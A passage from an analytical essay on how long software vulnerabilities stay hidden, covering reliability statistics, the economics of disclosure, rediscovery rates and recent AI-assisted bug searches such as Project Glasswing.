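The code from 2022 is exactly as flawed as the code from 2010 was at the same age, and 60 of its flaws are still undiscovered. It appears to be the safest because testers have found fewer flaws in it and found them sooner.

Qu suggests that the share of bugs found within one year is a fairer comparison, and reports a rise from 0% for 2010 to 69% for 2022. But this share has the same defect, as the fourth column of the example shows, because it counts only bugs found so far. For recent code, the bugs that take longer to find are missing from the total. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) dates the kernel's practice of recording which commit caused a bug to 2013. If that is right, a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed within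 a year would have had no such record, so Qu's search could not have found it, which would also help explain the 0%.

Better testing tools may well have shortened the lives of kernel bugs, as Qu believes, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. A fairer method would allow the same amount of time for finding flaws in each year's code. In the example, a researcher could count only the flaws found within four years of being written. All three years would then show 40 flaws with an average life of one year, and the apparent progress would disappear. However, this method leaves out the flaws that stayed hidden longest, which are the subject of this section.

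Bugs keep turning up long after a release. Shape of Code analyzed 53 kernel releases and found that 58% of the fixes made after a release came more than 200 days later. After those 200 days, the total number of fixes grew roughly with the cube root of the time since release. At that rate, a release has about twice as many fixes after eight years as after one.

### Flaws that never get a lifetime

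Nobody knows how many latent vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, so estimates of how long flaws stay hidden can't include them. Medical researchers studying survival after surgery face a similar problem, called right-censoring, when some patients are still alive, but they know how many there are and have a standard way to include them. Statisticians call the problem with vulnerabilities truncation, because the undiscovered flaws are missing from the data rather than recorded with an unknown end date.

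Once a flaw is public, researchers can count it even if it hasn't been fixed. *Understanding Software Vulnerabilities in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) examined 3,518 CVEs in 1,411 Java libraries and found that 341, or 9.7%, were still present in the latest release. These had gone unfixed for 11.3 years on average, much longer than the others had taken to fix. An average based only on completed fixes would exclude them.

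Other flaws disappear before anyone notices them. Shape of Code points out that developers remove many mistakes by deleting or rewriting the code around them. A developer tidying up the kernel removed one flaw about a year after it was introduced in 2015, without treating it as a security problem. It got a CVE number only because another developer brought it back six months later. In April 2026 a kernel developer proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of old networking code, which would also remove any undiscovered flaws in those lines and keep them out of the statistics.

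All three large studies cover open-source software, whose history outsiders can read. They don't measure how long flaws last in commercial products whose code is private. They also don't measure how long users were exposed, because they count a flaw's lifetime only until the maintainers change the code, before the patch gap begins. Nor does a lifetime show when someone first found the flaw, if that person kept quiet.

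### Why a new search raises the average

Suppose a project fixes 100 flaws a year, with an average age of two years. One year, a new tool finds 50 more flaws in the old code, with an average age of twelve years, and the project fixes those too. The average age of the flaws fixed that year rises to (100 × 2 + 50 × 12) / 150, or 5.3 years, even though new code is no worse than before and the program has 50 fewer flaws than it would have had without the tool.

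A new bug-finding tool should first raise the average age of the flaws being found, as it clears out old ones, and then lower it, as it catches new ones early. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected this pattern from modern fuzzing, which came into wide use around 2016. They compared memory flaws in Linux, the main target of fuzzers, with other Linux flaws up to 2020 and saw neither the rise nor the fall. One reason may be that fuzzers found old flaws over several rounds rather than all at once. Researchers reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB drivers in 2017 and another in 2019, and the later batch included some more than 13 years old. Also, most bugs that fuzzers found never received a CVE number, so they were not in the data.

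Average lifetimes have been rising. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured an increase of about 43 days per year across the projects they studied. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports an 85% rise in the average lifespan of vulnerabilities across several collections of open-source packages, with averages between 847 and 1,473 days. It describes lifespan as the time maintainers took to resolve a reported vulnerability, although averages that long suggest that the measurement includes time before the report. One explanation in the paper is that more people are looking for flaws and reporting them. Another possible explanation is that software is getting older, so it can contain older flaws.

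Qu's estimates of how long kernel bugs stay hidden depend heavily on the period studied. The first attempt used only fixes from 2025 and gave an average of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 over a longer period. For networking code, the averages were 5.2 and 2.9 years. Qu attributes the difference to developers working through old networking bugs in 2025. Part of it arises because the Git record begins in 2005, so a bug fixed in 2010 could not be recorded as more than five years old.

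People searched much harder for old flaws in 2026. The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from roughly 500 to more than 1,500, which *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) attributes mainly to people searching old code with AI. Microsoft's FORGE Lab ran one such search with an AI system called MDASH. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes the lab's reports to the kernel's developers, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. The flaws were more than eight years old on average, and three were over twenty.

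Eight years is about four times Qu's average, but the two figures measure different things. Qu's data include every documented bug that developers fixed within a few weeks of introducing it. Few such bugs are present when someone scans the code, so a scan mostly finds flaws that earlier searches missed. Microsoft's sample is also small and contains only findings the lab considered worth reporting.

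The average age of kernel bugs when they are fixed may well keep rising for a while. Kernel maintainers have also begun to use AI models to review new patches. A bug caught in review never enters the kernel, so it is not counted. Better review would therefore remove many of the youngest bugs from the data and raise the average further.

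## What a long clean record proves

The studies of lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody found. People who have to decide whether to rely on a component often know little about it except that it has worked well for a long time. Many of them reason roughly like this:

1. People have used the component heavily for decades without a disaster.
2. If it had serious flaws, ordinary use would have triggered most of them by now.
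3. Whenever a flaw caused trouble, somebody noticed and the maintainers fixed it.
4. People will go on using the component much as they have used it so far.
5. So the component has few serious flaws left, and it is unlikely to fail badly soon.

Reliability engineers have found that a long clean record is much better evidence that failures will be rare than that few flaws are left. It isn't very good evidence for either claim once somebody is trying to cause a failure.

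### How long a good record should last

Suppose a component has worked *n* times in a row and we know nothing else about it. Let *p* be the chance that it works on any one use. Before looking at the record, we treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives *p* a probability density of (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ. Averaging the chance of *m* further successes over that density gives:

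chance of *m* more successes = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 successful uses, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. The chance that the next 1,000 all succeed is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. So a system with a long clean record has roughly even odds of going that long again without a failure.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for running time. If we initially treat all failure rates as equally likely, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). One of the paper's examples is the rule that critical equipment on airliners should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. An observer with no other information would have to see a billion hours without failure before the odds of another billion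 were even, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

An observer may have good reasons to start out more confident, such as faith in the engineers. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how confident the observer must be. Suppose someone tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In their two worked cases, the tester must have put that chance at 46% or 50% before the test began, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the tester's earlier beliefs.

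Popular components accumulate operating hours much faster than a single test machine. A library that runs on a million computers accumulates a billion hours in six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this kind of use has shown some complex products to be very reliable, and mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990. But a million copies doing the same job largely repeat the same test, as did the processor cores that fuzzed FFmpeg.

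### Rare failures with most flaws still in place

The calculation so far uses one failure rate for the whole component. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield assume instead that each flaw in the component causes failures at its own steady rate λ, and that the maintainers remove it the first time it causes a failure. The chance that a flaw is still there after time *t* is then e^(−λ*t*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λ*t*).

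That contribution is small for a flaw that shows often, because the maintainers have almost certainly removed it. It is also small for a flaw that almost never shows. It is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), with e about 2.718. Adding up the worst case for *N* flaws gives a limit:

expected failure rate after time *t* ≤ *N* / (e*t*)

A component that started with 100 flaws and has run for 100,000 hours should therefore fail no more than once every 2,718 hours on average, however easy or hard its flaws are to trigger. Real systems usually do better, because they reach this limit only if all their flaws have the same failure rate. In a later paper, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a less pessimistic limit from evidence about how failure rates are typically distributed.

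The limit applies to failures, so a component can easily meet it while keeping most of its flaws. For example, a hypothetical library has 100 flaws. Ten each cause a failure about once every 100 hours of use, 20 each about once every 10,000 hours, and 70 each about once every 100 million hours.

| Hours of use | Flaws left | Average time between failures | Worst case under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
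| 0 | 100 | 10 hours | no limit |
| 1,000 | 88 | 550 hours | 27 hours |
| 100,000 | 70 | 1.3 million hours | 2,718 hours |
| 10 million | 63 | 1.6 million hours | 272,000 hours |

After 100,000 hours, failures are about 130,000 times rarer than at the start, so the library would seem almost perfect to its users, but 70 of the 100 flaws are still there. Using it a hundred times longer removes only seven more and barely changes the failure rate.

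Real programs also contain many flaws that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also followed the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

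Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, reach a similar limit using mathematics from the physics of heat. They argue that the failure rate of a large system stays below *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, and close to it over a wide range of *t*. They also prove that debugging removes only the minimum number of bugs needed for the tests to pass. The rest remain, and a change in how people use the system may trigger them later.

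So the second premise is false for flaws that ordinary use rarely triggers, and those may be the majority. A long clean record can justify confidence that failures will stay rare without showing that few flaws remain.

### Unnoticed failures and new uses

The third premise is that people notice failures and fix their causes. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if a flaw has to cause *d* failures before the maintainers identify it, the guaranteed limit becomes *d* times weaker. For example, if ten failures go undiagnosed for every one that leads to a fix, the limit is about ten times weaker. If nobody notices the failures, there is no guarantee.

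A long clean record is weaker evidence of security than of ordinary reliability. A crash is hard to miss, but a server that leaks its private key through a flaw like Heartbleed keeps running normally. Decades without a known disaster show only that nobody has detected one and traced it to the component.

All of these formulas depend on the fourth premise, that future use will resemble past use. When people start using a program in a new way, Bishop and Bloomfield treat the time it has already run as effectively zero for the newly used part. They saw signs of this in records from a family of telephone exchanges. The exchanges were sometimes more than ten times as reliable as the limit required, but failures became more frequent again after long use, probably because operators had installed exchanges at new sites, where different settings or habits of use triggered different faults.

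Brady and colleagues describe the same pattern in software companies. A debugging team quickly makes a program more reliable and then finds fewer and fewer bugs, but when the program goes to another tester, that person often finds several important bugs quite soon. The first team had concentrated its tests on the parts and uses it knew best, so its results were weak evidence of how reliable the program would be for anyone who used it differently.

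### Chosen inputs

An attack is the most extreme change of use. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, a flaw's failure rate is the chance, per hour, that someone sends an input that triggers it, so the rate depends on the sender as well as the code. The 70 rare flaws in the made-up library cause almost no failures because ordinary users almost never send the inputs that trigger them. An attacker who knows one of those inputs can send it immediately and as often as necessary.

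Suppose a library fails only when an eight-byte field contains one particular value out of about 18 billion billion. If it handled a billion random inputs every second for ten years, it would have a 1.7% chance of receiving that value. Somebody who finds the value by reading the code can trigger the failure on the first attempt. This is how 27 years of normal traffic could pass through OpenBSD without causing the crash that an AI model found in 2026.

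A system's safety under attack depends on how hard the triggering input is to find, and how often that input turns up by accident is a poor guide to that. Rare inputs are hard to find for an attacker who only sends random data, but rarity no longer predicts difficulty once the attacker reads the code, compares it with a similar bug elsewhere, or uses a better search tool. Tests of AI models have the same weakness if they cover only the requests that ordinary users make.

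### Two libraries of the same age

Two hypothetical libraries open the same kind of image file. Both are 20 years old, similarly skilled teams wrote them, and each has opened ten billion images without a known disaster. One is part of a popular messaging app, and strangers send it malicious images every day. The other is in hospital scanners that have never been connected to a network, and nobody has ever attacked it.

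The two records are equally reassuring about whether an ordinary image will crash a hospital's scanner tomorrow, but they are very different as evidence about security. The messaging library has survived about 7,300 days of attacks. If each day counts as one trial, the formula gives it a 7,301/7,302 chance of surviving the next. The scanner library has had no trials, so *n* is zero and the formula gives one half, which is what we assumed before counting its 20 years of use. Its security record would begin on the day the hospital connected its scanners to the internet.

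The figure for the messaging library is too favorable. Attackers copy one another, so 7,300 days of attacks may amount to a few tricks repeated many times. They also learn from failure and acquire better tools, so the next attack may be unlike any earlier one. An attack may also have succeeded unnoticed. Even so, the library's record is at least some evidence about attacks.

If the attacks on the messaging library prompted its team to fix its flaws, the scanner library probably has more flaws now, although none of this proves it. The messaging library would then have a long list of past vulnerabilities and the scanner library would have none, so somebody choosing between them by those lists would probably pick the less secure one.

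### Evidence that code improves with age

Most widely used software gets some attention from attackers and researchers, so a long clean record should be some evidence that it is secure. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* found little support for this. The data did not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for a long time.

Ozment and Schechter answered in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a more careful study of OpenBSD. They examined 15 versions over seven and a half years, beginning with the May 1998 release, and traced 140 vulnerabilities back through the code by hand. Of these, 87 were already in the first version. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. The margins of error (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap, so the fall was probably not due to chance.

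The improvement was slow. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fit the data suggested that people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end of the study period, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

The study's main weakness is that nobody knows how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities. If half as many people searched the old code in the second half of the study period, reports could have halved without the code getting any safer. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that vulnerability reports don't record how many people were searching, how skilled they were or how long they spent. They chose OpenBSD because its developers cared more than most about security, so the result may not carry over to code that gets less attention.

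In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code had been. Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD, but its flaws were shorter-lived on average. They suggest that Firefox's larger developer community, test releases and bug-tracking system may explain this. If so, Firefox may also have more known flaws per line partly because people searched it more thoroughly, which would make a short list of known flaws weaker evidence of quality.

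Google's data on Android support the same conclusion as the OpenBSD study. Google (2021) reported that most of Android's memory bugs were in new or recently changed code, and that about half were less than a year old. Google (2024) estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

Google calculated these ratios from average lifetimes, not from direct counts of flaws in old and new code. If flaws disappear exponentially with an average lifetime of 4.1 years, as in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, their density falls over five years by a factor of e^(5/4.1), or 3.4. An average lifetime of 2.5 years gives e^(5/2.5), or 7.4. These averages leave out undiscovered flaws, so code full of flaws that nobody can find would look just as good.

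Android's later history is stronger evidence. From about 2019, its developers increasingly wrote new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent mistakes such as buffer overflows, but they left most of the old code in place. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share then fell below 20% for the first time. The absolute number also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023. It would have stayed high if the old code had kept yielding flaws at the same rate. Google was also working to make the old code safer, so the passage of time does not explain the whole decline. Android is also a frequent target, which makes its old code more like the messaging library than the one in the scanners.

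### The quiet period after a release

A short clean record can also be misleading because new releases often go through a quiet period before their first vulnerability is found. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs and called this the honeymoon effect. In 62% of releases, the wait from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and the second, though it should be shorter if the easiest flaws surface first. The median wait for the first was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54.

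If flaws turned up at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer of the two in half of cases, and the median ratio would be 1. The effect is therefore real but moderate. The 700 releases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because releases of the same program often share flaws.

Clark and colleagues think attackers need time to get to know a new release. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found also affected earlier versions, so people had already missed it at least once. The early lull in discoveries was also much more pronounced when the first flaw was in new code. These results fit the idea that attackers do better with code they have already studied, although Clark and colleagues also suggest that a first discovery may attract more attackers.

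Windows XP had 28 known vulnerabilities in its first year. In the first year of its successor, Windows Vista, when XP was about six years old, people found 119 in XP and 66 in Vista. XP's first-year count was a very poor guide to how many vulnerabilities it contained. Vista's total was lower partly because attackers had had little time to study it.

Old code can have fewer flaws per line and still contain most of the flaws, because there is so much of it. These results are therefore consistent with the Android data, even though they show that most of the first flaws people find are in old code. Suppose nine-tenths of a new release is old code, and the rest has 3.4 times as many flaws per line. The old code then contains 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3.4), or 73%, of all the flaws. In OpenBSD, old code contained most of the vulnerabilities even though its density of them was about the same as in newer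 code. After seven and a half years, 61% of the code still dated from the first version in the study, and so did 62% of the vulnerabilities.

### Records that deserve weight

A long record of ordinary use is good evidence that a system will keep working under the same kind of use for a similar period. A company that runs an old payroll program on the same machines for the same task has good reason to value that record. The record becomes much weaker evidence if the company connects the program to the internet or gives it a new task.

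For security, the number of years matters less than how hard people have tried to break the component. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, part of a 2006 mailing-list debate, Christey proposed judging a program by how extensively it had been audited, who had audited it, and how complex the newly found flaws had become. The mail program Sendmail had a long and embarrassing history of vulnerabilities, but Christey pointed out that the recent ones were complex and hard to see. That suggests earlier searchers had already removed the easy ones.

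The same test can count against an old component, as it does with the simple overflow that lasted 17 years in FreeBSD. Finding a single bug that is easy to find in a component with a spotless record should lower confidence in the rest of it more than finding one that is very hard to find.

Cowan (2006), in *Re*, a reply on the same list, objected that a bad record is a very good predictor of future security, because a program's security changes only when something else changes, such as when a new maintainer takes over or a developer learns better habits. Cowan has a point about new code, which the same people will probably write in the same way. But a team's successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula to a development method that has worked every time so far. After five successful products, the chance that the sixth also succeeds is only 6/7, or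 86%, for an observer with no other information. Christey's criteria are better for old code, whose security depends on which flaws people have already removed.

The most convincing record would come from many skilled people who search in different ways, keep up their effort, and find fewer and harder flaws each year. Ozment and Schechter could show that reports were falling but not that the search effort was steady. Even an ideal record would cover only the flaws that the tools of its time could find. A new kind of search that finds almost nothing in an old component is stronger evidence of its security than several more years of use without reported problems.

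Some evidence doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that failures are rare from evidence that a system has no faults. The distinction matters under attack because an attacker can seek out a rare fault but can't use one that doesn't exist. A mathematical proof can rule out a fault for every possible input, and a memory-safe language can rule out whole classes of mistakes in the code it covers. But a memory-safe program can still let the wrong person log in, and a proof applies to a formal description that may not match the real system. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

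## Whether finding old flaws makes a system safer

A thorough search of an old component gives people better evidence about its security, but it doesn't by itself make anyone safer, because publishing a flaw also informs attackers. Security researchers have argued since the early 2000s about whether looking for flaws does more good than harm. The answer depends on depletion, where a system has fewer flaws left as people find and fix them, and on rediscovery, where different people independently find the same flaw, as happened with Heartbleed.

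The claim that searching helps needs four premises:

- The stock of flaws is finite, and small enough that removing some of them makes a difference.
- Fixes and other changes add few new flaws.
- Attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws.
- People install the fixes.

People took months to install the Heartbleed fix, so the premise about installation is never completely true. Most of the dispute has been about the other three premises.

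### The case for keeping quiet

In 2004 Rescorla set out the choice facing a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maintainers publish a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines that don't have the fix yet. Call the damage from these attacks *C*pub. If the researcher says nothing, there is no damage unless somebody else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumed the worst case, in which that person is always an attacker, who uses the flaw secretly for a while and does damage *C*priv. The secret then gets out and the public attacks follow anyway. If *p* is the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only when:

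*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If *p* is 10%, a report is justified only if the secret attacks would do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. If *p* is 80%, the threshold falls to a quarter as much.

Rescorla tied *p*, the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw, to depletion by assuming that people find flaws in random order. Under that assumption, *p* is no higher than the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. In a program with an enormous number of flaws, that share is tiny, so each report causes attacks and prevents almost none. On the reading of the data most favorable to depletion, half of a program's flaws surface in about two and a half years, but Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

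Even if every flaw surfaces eventually, not reporting a flaw delays the damage, and economists usually give later damage less weight. Rescorla calculated that at a discount rate of 3% a year, waiting reduces the cost of an attacker's discovery to 89% of its value today. Reporting is then worthwhile if the secret attacks would do at least 12% as much damage as the public ones. At a rate of 12%, they would have to do about half as much.

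The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that flaws are found in random order. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that long experience suggested different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla's paper concedes that some flaws may be obvious enough for several people to find while a large remainder stays hidden. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, a 2023 study of Chromium and Firefox, also provides evidence against a purely random order, since it found that some types of flaw were significantly more likely to be rediscovered than others.

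### One attacker against a large testing team

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), gave a reason to doubt that defenders could win by searching for bugs. In his example, a program has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to keep him out, has a large staff that can test for 10 million hours a year.

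In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs and a tester finds one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. These figures are wrong, because Brian's ten million hours of testing at one bug per 1,000 hours would find 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, giving him only a 1% chance. Anderson also expects Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years, but the chance is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

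The mistake makes Brian look more effective than he is, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's point. Brian works 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy can make up the difference by recruiting 100 volunteers. Anderson saw two better options for the defender. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs, or designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough to search completely.

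Anderson's conclusion depends on different testers finding different bugs. If Brian and Paddy both tended to find the easiest bugs first, Brian would be far more likely to have found Paddy's.

### Rediscovery rates before AI

In 2017, two American studies tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw, partly because intelligence agencies had to decide whether to report flaws or keep them for spying. The research organization RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the vulnerabilities within a year and less than 1% within 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. The average exploit stayed usable for 6.9 years.

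Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to software makers and found that 12.7% had a second, independent finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version had put the rate for the three products at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that many of the Chrome "duplicates" had come from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice.

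Both rates probably underestimate how often attackers would find a given flaw. RAND could count a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so it missed anyone else who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, but people have little reason to report a flaw again once the maintainers have fixed it. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

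A low rediscovery rate is also hard to interpret. According to RAND's slides in the Black Hat presentation *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, flaws may be so numerous that removing one barely helps, or so hard to find that few other people will succeed. Under Rescorla's formula, reporting a flaw at the 12.7% rate would be worthwhile only if secret attacks did almost seven times as much damage as public ones.

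### What a search costs now

For most of this period, expert time was scarce. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe mainly because attacking it wasn't worth an expert's time. Cheap automated searches remove that protection for everyone, but also let developers check their own code before release.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how cheap it has become to look for flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran their AI model on the operating system about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which produced the flaw from 1998 and several dozen other findings. The run that found the 1998 flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

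The security company Forescout, working on a smaller budget, used publicly available Claude models and existing security tools to search ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* reports that the system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and human review confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, of which 66 were new.

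Using the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. The automated analysis took about ten hours, and validation took another 80. An earlier Forescout project took about nine months of manual code analysis, but it covered 14 stacks, and the new figures exclude the work of building the system. Most of the remaining effort goes into deciding which findings are real. An attacker can skip much of that work, because one confirmed flaw may be enough.

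### Several teams find the same flaw

NGINX is a web server that runs on 29.7% of the websites whose server software can be identified, according to iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug*. On November 18, 2026, several security companies disclosed critical flaws in it. The best known, often called nginx2root, had been in every official release since 2015. The flaw is in NGINX's code for HTTP/2, which lets a browser send many requests over one connection. Each side keeps a total of how much data the other is ready to receive. An attacker could push NGINX's total past its limit and make the server copy data beyond the memory reserved for it.

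The flaw went unreported for eleven years, and then at least five teams found it before a fix came out. iTnews lists Wiz, Rapid7, Ikotas Labs, Metnir and Xint, and Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026) adds Palo Alto Networks. Xint said that its AI system for finding vulnerabilities, working without human guidance, found four of the company's five NGINX flaws. Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX* cites Xint's count of new flaws in NGINX security notices, which was two in all of 2025 and 26 in 2026 before this group of flaws.

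The teams' results overlapped only partly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX*, Ikotas Labs described one flaw, Wiz two and Xint five. Some of the teams had used AI models and worked with OpenAI, so they may have found the same flaw because they used similar tools. Attackers can use similar tools too, so the overlap still suggests that they could find the same flaw. One case can't establish how often separate teams find the same flaw, particularly since this one became famous partly because of how many teams found it.

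Keeping a flaw like this one secret, though, would not have protected anyone for long. If others are certain to rediscover a flaw soon, reporting it is better under Rescorla's formula whenever secret attacks would do any damage. Nobody had seen attackers using the NGINX flaws when the fixes came out, and the first published exploit needed about 128 gigabytes of traffic over a single connection.

### Estimating what remains

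When two searches find some of the same flaws, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both searches missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If 40% of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

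Forescout compared its results with 82 vulnerabilities that people already knew about in the stacks. The AI system found 33 of them, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, its 99 confirmed finds imply a total of:

82 × 99 / 33 = 246

The two searches together had found 82 + 99 − 33 = 148 different flaws, which leaves about 98 of the estimated total undiscovered. Even if the method's assumptions held, chance alone would give that total a margin of error of about 50 either way.

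The method's assumptions are weak. It requires the two searches to be independent, but Forescout's researchers used records of earlier investigations to write the 32 rules that defined what the system looked for. This probably made known flaws easier for the system to find than unknown ones. If so, its true success rate on all flaws is below 40%, and the total number of flaws is above 246.

The method also requires every flaw to be equally easy to find. Forescout's system was best at memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and worse at mistakes in logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker can predict. If the stacks also contained a thousand design flaws that neither search could detect, the calculation would still give 246. The 98 is therefore better read as a rough minimum for flaws of the kinds these searches can find. Some may already be gone from current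 versions, since Forescout believed only 54 of the 66 new flaws it found still affected the latest releases.

### Project Glasswing

None of this shows whether a large search reduces attacks. The best evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, so they could search their own software and open-source code for flaws before similar models became widely available.

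*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied 13 large American organizations with access to the new Anthropic model, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. Mosk measured how much each group's monthly disclosures changed between October 2025 and September 2026, and attributed the difference to the new model. This method assumes that both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage without the model. Mosk found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the American organizations got access, and no effect when the same test used a false launch date a year earlier.

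A second comparison used 26 large firms outside China. It ended in May 2026 because some of those firms may have gained access in June.

| Change at firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40% |
| Share already under attack when disclosed | down about 70% | down about 60% |
| Share attacked within three months | no clear change | down about two-thirds |
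| Number attacked within three months | too few cases to estimate reliably | no clear change |

The average firm with access had disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month, and Mosk estimates that the model added about 36. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the firms were not just reporting trivial bugs. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. The median wait between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not just publishing old reports. They also fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

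The 70% fall in zero-day attacks is a fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already using, not in the number of attacks. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws a month and attackers are already using two of them. If an AI search adds another 100 that nobody is attacking, the share falls from 2% to 1%, but the number of attacks stays the same. This is roughly what happened. About 6.5 of the flaws that these firms disclosed each month came under attack within three months, both before and after the launch.

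Mosk concludes that attackers were not using the extra flaws, and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. The data don't yet show that the search prevented attacks. Any such effect would probably take time to appear, because before the launch attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year. The figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

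The model also affected people who didn't have it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding flaws in 2024, many of whom earn rewards for reporting them. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no less likely to be active, though some of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the researchers did move to other firms' code, part of the benefit went to software that the model had not searched. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, and outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

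Mosk notes several other limits:

- The study counts disclosed flaws, so it cannot show how many remain. Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, far more than the roughly 470 extra disclosures a month in Mosk's estimate.
- Anthropic chose the firms. The Chinese firms are smaller, follow stricter disclosure rules and have AI tools of their own, so the study compares Mythos Preview with those tools, not with having no AI.
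- Mosk could see when firms released fixes but not when users installed them.

### Who gets the model first

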